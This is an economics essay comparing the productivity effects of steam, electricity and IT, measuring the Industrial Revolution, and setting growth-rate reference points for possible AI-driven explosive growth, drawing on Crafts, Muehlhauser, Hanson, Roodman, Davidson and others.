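There were few steam engines in the early decades, and they were expensive to run. In 1830, steam supplied Britain with 160,000 horsepower, no more than water did, and the engines made up about 1.5% of the country's capital. A horsepower of steam cost a Lancashire textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Engineers then learned to build safe boilers for high-pressure engines, which needed far less coal, and the cost fell to £8 by 1870 and £4 by 1910. Even in 1870, mining and cotton textiles used almost half of all steam power, while farming and most services used hardly any.

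These figures could leave out spillovers, so Crafts made a generous allowance for them by supposing that steam had caused all the total factor productivity growth in the cotton, wool and iron industries between 1780 and 1860. That would have added only 0.22 percentage points a year, and steam would still have contributed less than IT did before 1995.

The table compares the three technologies. The cumulative gains compound the yearly contributions.

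| Technology | Country and period | Best stretch (points a year) | Cumulative gain over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1910 | 0.38 (1850–70) | About 23% |
| Electricity | United States, 1899–1929 | 0.98 (1919–29) | About 18% |
| IT | United States, 1974–2012 | 1.50 (1995–2004) | About 40% |

The periods differ in length, and computer prices are adjusted for quality while the prices of steam engines and electrical machinery are not. When a computer becomes twice as fast but costs the same, American statisticians record a fall in price. Crafts estimated that this adjustment raised IT's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without it, IT's contribution before 1995 would still have been much larger than steam's, but only about the same as electricity's in 1899–1929.

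Electricity easily beat the internet in Mowshowitz's polls on the Technological Richter Scale, but it doesn't in these estimates. One reason may be that the electricity figures stop in 1929. Byrne and colleagues mention that American productivity growth slowed after the first surge from electrification and later picked up. The voters may also have considered how badly they would cope without electricity today, which growth accounting does not measure.

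### Why the gains came late

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists call this *Solow's paradox*. Companies had by then spent billions of dollars on computers, but analysts could not show that the machines had contributed much, according to *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (Oliner and Sichel, 1994).

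Part of the explanation is that computer hardware earned only 1% of income between 1974 and 1990. Although the stock of hardware grew by 28.8% a year, it contributed only about 0.29 percentage points a year to growth. To contribute a full point, the stock would have had to double every year. Crafts thinks the real puzzle is why economists expected more. By his figures, IT as a whole was already adding 0.69 points a year in that period, more than steam did at its peak.

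Paul David's account of electric motors explains why even the firms that bought the new machines gained so little at first, which a small share of income doesn't explain. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all the machines through overhead shafts, so owners packed the machines into tall, cramped buildings. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that owners in the 1880s began replacing the engine with one large electric motor and left everything else as it was, much like the factory owner in Mary Daly's speech. The big gains came 30 or 40 years later, after a generation of managers had worked out that motors could be small. With a motor on each machine, they could arrange the machines in the order that materials moved through the factory. Brynjolfsson said that, according to David, productivity then rose by 100% or more.

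Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, describes a *productivity J-curve*, which he developed with Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock. Suppose a firm with 100 workers takes ten off production to redesign how it works. Its measured output per worker drops by 10%, which understates its productivity because statisticians don't count the new design as output. Once the design is in use, output rises, but they don't count the design as an input either, so they overstate productivity growth. Syverson and his co-authors found that the understatement can last well over a decade and add up to more than 10% of productivity.

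The J-curve makes it hard to judge a new technology early, because weak productivity growth could mean either that gains are on the way or that the technology doesn't do much. Byrne and colleagues suggested in 2013 that mobile devices and constant connectivity might raise productivity after a delay, as the personal computer had. But Syverson's figures show American labour productivity growing by only about 1.5% a year throughout the 2010s, so that decade brought no productivity boom.

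Whether the delays are getting shorter depends on when each technology is taken to have begun. Crafts counts about 80 years for steam, starting with Watt's patent, and 40 for electricity, starting with the first commercial power stations. The IT productivity boom began about 15 years after the personal computer appeared. But Daly started with Faraday's experiments and got nearly a hundred years for electricity, and starting with the first electronic computers of the 1940s would give IT a delay of about 50 years. A forecaster who uses these delays to date AI's effects has to decide whether AI began with ChatGPT or with the research of the 1950s, a difference of almost seventy years.

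### What output statistics miss

Output statistics count most things at their price, so they leave out most of the value of a free search engine or online encyclopaedia. *Consumer surplus* is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. If a free map service is worth $20 a month to a driver, she gets $20 a month of consumer surplus, but output statistics count only things like the advertising that pays for the service.

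Brynjolfsson and his colleagues have used *choice experiments* to estimate this surplus. They ask people whether they would give up a service for a while in return for money. They vary the sum to see how many people accept each offer, and from this they estimate what the service is worth to them. The group has also developed GDP-B, a measure that counts the benefits people get from goods as well as what they spend. Brynjolfsson told Krugman that the digital revolution creates trillions of dollars of benefit that people don't pay for.

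Counting trillions of dollars' worth of free digital services could considerably change estimates of the internet's effect. Suppose these services rose in value from zero to $3 trillion a year over 20 years, in an economy whose annual output is now $30 trillion. Including them would raise growth by about half a percentage point a year, close to IT's whole measured contribution in 2004–12.

However, statisticians also missed much of the benefit from earlier inventions. Krugman pointed to the enormous improvements in public health in the first half of the twentieth century, and Brynjolfsson agreed that nobody had properly measured the consumer surplus from smallpox vaccines. Most people would also pay far more than their current bill to keep their electricity. Counting consumer surplus for the internet but not for electricity would therefore overstate the internet's relative impact. Brynjolfsson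 now thinks that the slow reorganisation of firms explains more of the disappointing productivity growth after 2005 than mismeasurement does.

Adding up individual answers from choice experiments can exaggerate what everyone would lose if a social network disappeared. Someone might want $50 to leave the network for a month while all her friends stay on it, but much less if they left too.

The experiments are still useful for judging the internet's effect on daily life, especially outside the United States. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues compared 12 digital goods across countries and found that they made up a larger share of people's total welfare in middle-income countries such as Mexico and Brazil than in richer ones. A poor person with a smartphone can use a free service as much as a rich person can. These benefits spread much more widely than the productivity boom, which was mostly American.

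### What would have happened otherwise

Growth accounting measures what a technology contributed, but not how much poorer people would have been without it, since they would have used something else.

The economic historian Robert Fogel studied this problem in the 1960s, using American railways. He compared the cost of moving freight by rail with the cost of moving it by canal and wagon. The difference is the *social saving*. As a made-up example, suppose that moving a year's freight cost $500 million by rail and would have cost $900 million by boat and wagon. The social saving is $400 million, or 4% of output in a $10 billion economy. If that economy grows by 3% a year, losing the railways would set it back by little more than a year, even though they carry nearly all its freight.

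Crafts quotes Fogel's conclusion that "no single innovation was vital for economic growth in the nineteenth century". Nick von Tunzelmann found a similar result for steam, estimating that Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1% lower if Watt had never improved the steam engine.

The size of a social saving depends on what the technology is compared with. Crafts calculated one for steam by comparing the engines of 1910 with those of 1870. In constant prices, a horsepower cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, when Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower. The saving was £3.9 × 9.66 million, or about £37.7 million, which was 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, that is about 0.05 percentage points of growth a year. A comparison with water wheels would have given a different answer, and there may not have been enough rivers to supply that much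 power.

A social saving can be too high because it assumes that people would have shipped just as much at the higher price. Without railways, some farmers would have sold their crops closer to home. It can also be too low because it leaves out changes that cheap transport makes possible, such as larger cities. Gary Hawke found that such changes were unimportant in the early decades of Britain's railways, because canals had already allowed Birmingham and Manchester to grow.

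The same problem affects the figures for IT. Without the internet, companies would probably have built more private networks and sent more faxes. They could also have spent their computer budgets on other equipment, which would have raised productivity too. Crafts therefore calls the results of growth accounting gross contributions, not net ones. In the figures from Byrne and colleagues, the contribution of other kinds of capital rose slightly during the boom, from 0.33 to 0.44 points a year, so computers did not simply crowd out other investment. But it might have risen further without them. These gross figures probably overstate IT's impact compared with a world without it, unless its spillovers were large enough to offset this.

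### A working figure for "internet-sized"

An internet-sized impact can be defined as one extra percentage point of labour productivity growth a year for ten years, which leaves output per hour about 10% higher than otherwise. The range around this figure comes from the American boom of 1995–2004.

| | Extra growth (points a year) | Duration | Cumulative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 9 years | About 6% |
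| Working figure | 1.0 | 10 years | About 10% |
| High | 1.5 | 9 years | About 14% |

The low case counts only the rise in IT's own contribution, from 0.77 to 1.50 points a year. The high case assumes IT caused the whole acceleration in productivity, including the part from industries that don't make IT. Syverson says productivity booms from earlier general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 points a year for a decade or two, so the working figure is at the bottom of his range. The top of his range, 1.5 points a year for 20 years, would raise output per hour by about 35%, far more than IT did during its boom.

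The working figure for the internet is a rise in the level of productivity rather than a permanent rise in its growth rate, since American productivity growth returned to its old rate after 2004. By this measure, electricity's effect in the 1920s was about as large as the internet's, adding 0.98 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years.

The figure leaves out what IT contributed before and after the boom. Including those years, the gain from 1974 to 2012 is about 40%. But ordinary productivity growth of about 1.5% a year already includes a steady contribution from computers, and forecasters who expect an AI boom expect growth above that rate. If "as big as the internet" means everything that computers have ever done, the right comparison is the 40%, and AI would have about four decades to match it.

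The figure also leaves out free services, and it covers the United States, which gained more than other rich countries because it made so much of the technology. The low case is probably the better guide for claims about Europe, and productivity figures alone are not enough to support claims about daily life.

If American output per hour grew by 1.5% a year without AI, it would be 16% higher in 2036 than in 2026. With an internet-sized impact from AI, it would be about 28% higher.

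## Measuring the Industrial Revolution

Growth went back to its old rate when the American productivity boom ended in 2004, but it never did after the Industrial Revolution. The early gains were small, but they continued for two centuries, spread to most of the world, and changed how long people lived as well as how much they produced. Someone who calls AI "another Industrial Revolution" could be predicting a repeat of any part of this, and those predictions differ enormously in size.

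### Six measures over three thousand years

Luke Muehlhauser's six measures of well-being come from his 2017 study, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* He listed the aspects of well-being that seemed most fundamental to him, then looked for a measure of each with estimates going back to about 1000 BCE.

| Aspect | Measure | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Life expectancy at birth | Varied by about 5 years before industry, then rose by about 36 by 2000 |
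| Economic well-being | Output per person | At most about $200 a year until 1800, $6,539 in 2000 |
| Economic well-being | Share of people in extreme poverty | Nearly everyone for most of history, then a steep fall |
| Energy | Food, fuel and raw materials captured per person | A very slow rise until just after 1800, then a steep one |
| Technology | War-making capacity | Earlier changes were tiny compared with those after 1800 |
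| Political freedom | Share of people living in a democracy | 0.69% in 1800, then a steep rise |

War-making capacity is an odd measure of well-being, but Muehlhauser chose it because armies left unusually good records, and because a society that can send bombs around the world in hours can send people and goods just as fast. He found no long-run measure of happiness, so the study can't show that people became happier. He also found no long-run measure of social life, such as trust and the quality of relationships, and he gave up on estimating how many people were enslaved, though he thought this might be the best measure of political freedom.

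The lines are flat before 1800 partly because of how he drew them. No worldwide data on life expectancy or poverty exist for most of the period, so he used a gently rising line to represent what historians believe. His figures for energy and war, from the historian Ian Morris, cover only the leading regions of East and West. The charts are better evidence of how much the measures changed after 1800 than of how little they changed before. Even if the estimate of ancient life expectancy were wrong by ten years, most of the 36-year gain would remain.

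Muehlhauser found no disaster in recorded history with an effect of this size. He estimates that the Black Death killed 9.7% of the world's people, yet neither population nor life expectancy shows a lasting effect. He also calculated that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to American life expectancy, less than a tenth of the gain since 1800. An AI that cured cancer and did nothing else would therefore have a much smaller effect than the Industrial Revolution.

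He assumed that the Industrial Revolution caused these changes, but he thinks this assumption is "quite plausibly wrong". Historians usually date the revolution to 1760–1830 in Britain, while many of the worldwide measures turned upwards between 1800 and 1880. The cause doesn't affect the size of the change, but it matters more to someone who attributes the change to particular machines and expects AI to have a similar effect.

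### How fast output grew

Muehlhauser took his output figures from the economist Bradford DeLong, who estimated world output per person in 1990 dollars. The yearly growth rate for each period is (end ÷ start)^(1/years) − 1, with output per person in 1800 set at $200, the top of DeLong's pre-industrial range.

| Period | Output per person | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | $200 to $300 | 0.8% |
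| 1850–1900 | $300 to $679 | 1.6% |
| 1900–2000 | $679 to $6,539 | 2.3% |
| 1800–2000 | $200 to $6,539 | 1.8% |

Output per person rose about 33-fold over the two centuries, but that figure includes an adjustment for new kinds of goods. DeLong (1998) estimated that people spend about three-quarters of their money on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he "somewhat arbitrarily" multiplied the growth since then by four. Without this adjustment, which he left out of an alternative series, the rise is about eightfold.

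Newer estimates fall in between. Bolt, Timmer and van Zanden (2014), in *GDP per capita since 1820*, found that output per person rose tenfold by 2010. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024) reports a rise of 1,271% between 1820 and 2020, to 13.7 times the 1820 level. Some of the difference must come from changes in method, because going from 10 to 13.7 times in a decade would have required growth of over 3% a year, even with a pandemic in 2020. The results depend on which year's prices historians use to compare incomes across countries. In a later OECD chapter, Bolt concluded that 1990 prices still give the most plausible figures.

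| Series | Rise in output per person | Growth a year | Growth needed to repeat it in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeLong, with new goods, 1800–2000 | 33-fold | 1.8% | 42% |
| DeLong, without new goods, 1800–2000 | 8-fold | 1.1% | 23% |
| Bolt and colleagues, 1820–2010 | 10-fold | 1.2% | 26% |
| Maddison Project, 1820–2020 | 13.7-fold | 1.3% | 30% |

Demis Hassabis predicted that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a decade. As the last column shows, even one Industrial Revolution in a decade would require output per person to grow by at least 23% a year. The 33-fold rise is the fairer comparison for AI if forecasters count the benefit of entirely new products, and the rise of 10 to 14 times is fairer if they use ordinary output statistics.

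### What people saw at the time

Someone who lived from 1760 to 1830 would have seen little of this growth. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano lists a doubling of world output that ended in 1860 and took about a century. That is growth of only 0.7% a year, and part of it went to feeding a larger population. In the Maddison Project's data, the world economy accelerates only after 1820, half a century after Watt's patent.

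Britain industrialised first, but steam added little to its productivity before 1830, and Robert Allen found that wages stagnated for decades before workers shared in the gains. In the discussion of his post *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), the researcher Ben Garfinkel summarises Allen's theory that a trade boom had already made English wages unusually high, which gave employers a reason to build labour-saving machines.

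By DeLong's figures, world output per person grew by about 8% a decade between 1800 and 1850. An internet-sized impact adds about 10% over a single decade. The figures cover different places, and the first is total growth while the second is growth on top of the usual rate. Still, the comparison shows that the Industrial Revolution was remarkable because growth continued and later accelerated, not because it was fast at first. Modest growth in AI's first decades would therefore be compatible with an eventual impact on that scale, but not with Hassabis's version, in which the whole impact comes within ten years.

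### Three meanings of "as big as the Industrial Revolution"

**The same total gain** could mean the same gain in dollars or the same multiplication of output. DeLong's figures rise by $6,339 per person between 1800 and 2000, so adding that amount again to the 2000 level would only double it. The other series give nearly the same result, because almost all of the 2000 level was added after 1800. Multiplying output per person by 14 or 33 again is a far larger claim.

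Both versions also need a time period. If AI produced a 14-fold gain over a world without it in two centuries, it would add only about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. That rate is close to the one point a year in an internet-sized impact, but it would last for 200 years instead of ten.

One way to define an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's is that AI multiplies the growth rate by the same factor. By Christiano's count, world output took 200 years to double before 1765 and 20 years before 1995, so growth became about ten times as fast. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, estimates that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019. Another tenfold acceleration would make it double roughly every two years, or grow about 41% a year. The ratio isn't useful for output *per person*, which grew so little before 1800 that any later growth is an enormous multiple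 of it.

**The same change in how people live and who holds power.** Another 36 years of life expectancy would take the world average past 100. Some of Muehlhauser's other measures can't rise by the same amount again, such as the share of people living in a democracy, which can't exceed 100%. Power also shifted between countries. Bolt and colleagues found that the richest countries were about five times as wealthy as the poorest in 1820 and more than thirty times as wealthy in 1950. If AI gave one country a decisive military advantage, it could shift power as much as industrialisation did while adding almost nothing to world output.

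| Meaning | If it took ten years | If it took a century |
|---|---|---|
| Same gain in dollars per person | 7% a year | 0.7% a year |
| Same multiplication of output per person (14 to 33 times) | 30% to 42% a year | 2.7% to 3.5% a year |
| Same multiplication of the growth rate | World output doubles every two years by the end | The same, but reached more slowly |
| Same change in lives and power | No particular growth rate | No particular growth rate |

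In the first two rows, the growth is in addition to what would have happened without AI. Two people who agree that AI will be "as big as the Industrial Revolution" could therefore differ by a factor of about sixty in the growth they expect.

An *Industrial-Revolution-sized* impact can be defined as a lasting rise in the growth rate of the world economy, together with a comparable change in living conditions. On the weakest reading, annual growth in output per person would rise by at least 1.3 percentage points and stay higher for the foreseeable future. Anyone who expects the whole change within a few decades is making a much stronger claim and should state the growth rate it requires.

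### Farming and the sequence of growth modes

Muehlhauser thinks the agricultural revolution is the best candidate for another change of this size, but it happened before written records began. The economist Robin Hanson tried to measure it in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998). He took DeLong's estimates of world output, replaced the oldest population figures with newer ones, and extended the series back to two million BCE. He then tried to reproduce the whole series with a few *growth modes*, periods in which output doubled at a steady rate.

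He fitted two versions. One adds the modes together. In the other, which he prefers, an old mode and a new one can complement or replace each other, so a transition can be gradual or sudden.

| Growth mode | When it became dominant (simple version) | Doubling time (simple version) | Doubling time (preferred version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 2,000,000 BCE | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 4700 BCE | 860 years | 909 years |
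| Transition to industry | 1730 | 58 years | Not needed |
| Industry | 1903 | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Farming made growth about 250 times as fast as it had been under hunting. Industry made it 57 times as fast as under farming in the simple version, and 144 times as fast in the preferred one. By this measure farming was the bigger change, but nobody could have noticed it, because output that doubles every 860 years grows by only about 2.4% in 30 years.

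Farming also did much less than industry for living standards. Until about 1800, higher output mostly led to more people instead of richer ones, because populations grew until food was scarce again. Economists call this a *Malthusian* economy, after Thomas Malthus. Roodman notes that material living standards may even have declined. Farming would rank above industry if judged by growth, but probably below it if judged by the life of an ordinary person.

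Christiano's tenfold acceleration starts from the eighteenth century, when growth was already speeding up. In Hanson's simple version, which starts from the average of the farming era, growth accelerated 57-fold. Another 57-fold acceleration would shorten the doubling time of world output from 19 years to four months, and the economy would become eight times as large every year.

Hanson made a similar calculation for a possible next mode, assuming that it would speed up growth by as much as one of the earlier transitions had. The new doubling time would be between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks in his preferred version, and between about 18 days and four years in the simple version. Both versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, so we can't use history to choose between the forecasts. Even the preferred version gives a doubling time for industry of 6.3 years, far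 below the 19 years that the latest doubling took. Hanson attributes such gaps to the economy still being in a long transition.

His sample is also tiny, with two transitions in human history and a comparison with the growth of animal brains. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he admits that the data on the hunting and early farming eras are "pretty poor". In his December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) says the pattern only "weakly suggests" that a much faster mode might appear within a century.

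### A sudden change or a long acceleration

Hanson's modes are separate periods with sharp differences between them. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that growth had instead been accelerating throughout history. More people have more ideas, and anyone can use a good idea once it spreads. Better techniques then support a larger population, which has still more ideas. Garfinkel calls this the *Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis*. Roodman writes the relationship roughly as:

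growth rate = s × (output)^B

Here *s* is a constant, and *B* determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is 0, every doubling takes the same time. If *B* is 1, as Kremer found for population, the growth rate doubles whenever output does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 50, then 25, and the total never exceeds 200 years however many follow. The formula therefore predicts infinite output after 200 years. With Roodman's estimate of about 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before, and the formula predicts infinite output after about 315 years.

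No real quantity can become infinite, and earlier forecasts of this kind failed. In 1960, apparently as a joke, Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a similar curve for population until it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Roodman added random shocks to the formula and fitted it to world output since 10,000 BCE. Most of the actual figures fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the paths his model generates, and the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047. He reports the same year in a newer paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2026). He uses this result to challenge the ordinary expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and poorer countries catch up. He doesn't present 2047 as a literal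 forecast.

His own test counts against perfectly smooth acceleration. When he fitted the model to the data up to 1700 and used it to predict output in 1820, actual output was at the 95th percentile of the predictions. He repeated the test for later dates, each time adding the earlier data, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break with the past even in a model designed to treat it as part of a trend. Growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

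Garfinkel challenged Kremer's data, finding that the population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE apparently come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. Federico and Tena (2023) likewise say that historical estimates of world population, including the widely used ones by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, rest on intuition with little or no evidence. When Garfinkel fitted Kremer's formula to population before 1700, his range for B ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes the value for steady growth. He concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

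Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, accepted much of this criticism. He showed that the evidence for acceleration between farming and industry depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. If the population grew fivefold between then and 1700, the same growth rate since 10,000 BCE would have multiplied it about 13,000 times before the year 1. That is too large to be true, so growth must have sped up. But if the population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase, which is far more plausible and needs no acceleration. An error of about a factor of two in the estimate could therefore remove the evidence.

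Christiano and Garfinkel still disagree about the figures after 1500, which are more reliable. Christiano argues that these figures show growth speeding up continually, as his theory predicts. Garfinkel replies that a transition lasting a few centuries would look the same, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas boosted the Old World's population largely independently of any long-run trend. Growth clearly accelerated during the Industrial Revolution, but the data aren't good enough to show whether this continued an earlier acceleration. Garfinkel's doubts about the early data also apply to Hanson's estimate for farming.

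If the Industrial Revolution was a one-off, no trend points to another, and a forecaster needs a specific reason to think AI could cause one. This doesn't rule out another jump. Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in separate episodes and gives "significant weight" to the possibility that these episodes have ended, but he points out that Hanson expected an even faster mode of growth because he believed growth accelerates in episodes. If acceleration is instead the long-run rule, a forecaster should expect more of it by default and has to explain why growth has slowed since the 1970s.

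A good explanation for the slowdown is that people had fewer children as they became richer, so higher output stopped producing more people to have ideas. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change, combined with standard theories of how ideas drive growth, explains both the acceleration over 10,000 years and the steady growth of output per person in leading economies over the last 150. On this account, growth would accelerate again only if something else, such as AI that does research, did the work that additional people would have done.

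Even a doubtful theory of acceleration can matter to someone setting a ceiling. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory a 20% chance of being true and, if it is, a 25% chance that AI restarts the acceleration by 2060. That is a 5% chance of growth beyond anything in the record, so she can't set her ceiling at the growth rates of the past two centuries and claim only a 1% chance of being wrong.

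## Setting reference points that history does not supply

History alone can't set a ceiling on AI's impact if AI could exceed every past case. Someone in 1700 who assumed that output could never grow faster than it had under farming would have set the ceiling too low by a factor of more than sixty, according to the round figures in Robin Hanson's post *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*.

Forecasters who want to consider changes larger than the Industrial Revolution have to imagine them. They also need a unit of measurement for each one, or nobody could tell whether AI's impact had become that large.

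| Reference point | Unit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive growth | Yearly growth of world output | 30%, a doubling in about 2.6 years |
| A century in a decade | Years of ordinary technical progress per calendar year | Ten |
| Industrial explosion | Time in which robots and factories double their own number | About a year at first, perhaps weeks later |
| Loss of humanity's dominant position | None, since it either happens or doesn't | AI, not people, decides what happens on Earth |

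Davidson chose 30% because it is roughly ten times the recent growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also require output to be 30% above its highest level in any earlier year. Otherwise, growth would count as explosive if the world economy lost half its output in a disaster and recovered a year later.

### What changes when machines can replace workers

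The usual growth model combines labour and capital to give output. With the weights that Erdil and Besiroglu use, it is:

output = A × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3

*A* is total factor productivity. Doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by 23%. Davidson gives the example of handing out laptops, which stops being useful once there is nobody left to use them.

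Capital is *accumulable*, meaning that higher output pays for more of it. Labour isn't accumulable in rich countries today, because people there don't have more children when output rises. AI that could do any job would make labour accumulable again, since a company could buy more AI workers as it now buys more machines.

Take an economy with $100 worth of machines, including AI workers, that produces $150 a year and saves 20% of it. In the first year it buys another $30 worth of machines and AI workers. It then has 30% more of everything it needs for production, so output also rises by 30%, to $195, and keeps growing by 30% a year.

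Now suppose a fixed number of people do the work instead. The first $30 of new machines raises output by only about 8%, because 1.3^0.3 is about 1.08, and later purchases add even less. After ten years, the economy with AI workers produces about $2,070 a year, while the one with human workers produces about $242 and its growth has slowed to about 3%.

This example assumes that a dollar's worth of machines produces $1.50 a year, which is possible only if AI workers are cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth exceeds 30% if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the share of output that people save. At a 20% saving rate, which is normal for Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. They estimated that chips to match a human brain would cost about that much, based on a best guess that the brain performs 10^15 calculations a second.

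That guess could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. At $150,000 per AI worker, the same model gives growth of only about 6% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu say that the price of computing halves about every 2.5 years, so a tenfold error would delay explosive growth by a little over eight years. Their calculation leaves out the cost of robots and the effect of enormous demand on chip prices. They also assume that machines hardly wear out. If machines lost 30% of their value each year, people would have to save 40% of output, as some East Asian countries have done.

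This calculation holds technology constant, but if AI workers also do research, *A* rises too. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate from American data which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25%. An economy that doubles its workers, machines and researchers would then produce 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 times as much. Output would grow by more than the inputs did, so growth would speed up. It would not speed up if land, or another input that nobody can make more of, were so important that doubling everything else raised output by less than about 60%.

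Economists disagree about how far bottleneck tasks would weaken this feedback. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), such tasks slow growth in recent models by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, but in a model by Davidson and his co-authors, growth can still accelerate without limit if automation advances fast enough.

Growth could also pass 30% for a few years without any lasting change in its rate. If AI raised output tenfold over eight years and then raised it no further, output would grow by about 33% a year over those eight years. Annual growth depends heavily on how long the rise takes, since even a 10,000-fold rise requires only 12% a year if it takes 80 years.

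### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) measure technical progress instead of output. They ask readers to imagine that every development they would expect by 2125, if progress continued at the pace of the last hundred years, arrives within ten years. If the century after 1925 had been compressed into ten years, people would have landed on the moon in mid-1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

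Human research effort grows by about 4% a year, which would multiply it by about 50 over a century. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would have to grow about 600-fold, or 90% a year, to fit that century's progress into a decade. The increase has to be so large because discoveries get harder as a field advances and people working on a problem at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts.

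They think AI could supply this much research. They estimated in early 2025 that the computing power available to run AI was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and that the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together, these trends would allow the number of AI researchers to grow 25-fold a year. In their cautious scenario, the number grows fivefold a year once AI does as much research as people do. That is still a ten-million-fold increase in a decade, which produces more than 300 years of progress in their simplest model.

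AI research could also make AI itself better. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains that for this feedback to accelerate progress, doubling the research effort on AI algorithms, with no extra chips, must at least double their quality. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such acceleration is about as likely as not. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that having more AI systems doing research is not enough if they can't take over the tasks that still need people, because those tasks eventually limit the speed of progress.

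A century of progress in a decade would mean slightly less than explosive growth in output. If output per person normally grows by 2% a year, it becomes 7.2 times as high over a century, and achieving the same increase in ten years takes growth of about 22% a year. Even that rate assumes that every discovery reaches factories and households immediately. If scientists made a century's worth of discoveries by 2040, the economy could still take decades to use them.

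### Factories that build factories

Better technology raises physical output only once somebody builds the equipment. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note from the Oxford institute Forethought, describes three stages in which AI could speed up that building. AI would first direct human workers, for instance by watching them through phone cameras and giving them advice. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot factories would build more robots and factories. In the last stage, microscopic machines would do the building.

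One estimate is that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run firms and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs, then rounds down from twelve. This probably counts some gains twice, since well-run firms are productive partly because their workers are good.

For factories that run without people, the doubling time follows from a simple ratio:

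doubling time ≈ value of the factory's buildings and equipment ÷ value it adds in a year

A factory worth $1 billion that makes $1 billion of new equipment a year can pay for a copy of itself in one year. If it makes only $500 million, it needs two. Davidson and Hadshar apply this to American manufacturing, which in 2022 added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. The answer is 5.4 ÷ 2.6, or about two years. (They print the formula upside down and the sums in billions, but their worked example makes the intended calculation clear.)

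If each new machine starts work at once and helps to build the next, the doubling time is about 1.4 years rather than two. But this assumes that factories reinvest all the value they add, leaving nothing for people to consume. At the 20% saving rate from the earlier example, the same factories would grow by about 10% a year and take seven years to double. The figures also leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on, which would have to expand as well.

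Davidson and Hadshar shorten the doubling time to about a year or less, because AI managers could make factories two to four times as productive. As a check, they calculate how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year, and they assume a robot could do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, by working day and night at the pace of the best workers. At a price of $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months. They lengthen this to one or two years to allow for building new factories, then shorten it again because AI would replace the engineers and managers.

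An initial doubling time of about a year seems optimistic. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and even solar panels, smartphones and electric cars took about two years at their fastest. Davidson and Hadshar themselves end their appendix with an estimate of "a few years".

The doubling time would shrink as robots became cheaper to make. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles, based on how costs have fallen in other industries. Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings in the number of robots, and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. The total stays below six years however many doublings follow, so something outside the calculation has to end the growth, as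 with Roodman's formula for world output.

### What would end the growth

Energy gives the clearest limit on growth. Erdil and Besiroglu compare the sunlight that reaches the Earth with the energy people use. They calculate that energy use could grow a thousandfold by one estimate and roughly 10,000-fold by another. If the economy grew by 30% a year and became no more energy-efficient, it would reach the limit after 26 to 35 years.

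**Heat** limits the use of energy sources other than sunlight. Davidson and Hadshar point out that the planet would become uninhabitable if people generated much more energy than it receives from the sun. Serious harm would begin at far lower levels. A hot body radiates energy in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so generating a tenth as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun would warm it by about 6°C. An economy that ran on nuclear fusion might therefore have less room to grow than one that ran on sunlight.

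**Land** would run out sooner than sunlight if cities and factories had to spread as fast as output grew. Erdil and Besiroglu say that only 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up. That leaves room for about a 67-fold increase, which would take 16 years at 30% annual growth. People could delay the limit by building upwards.

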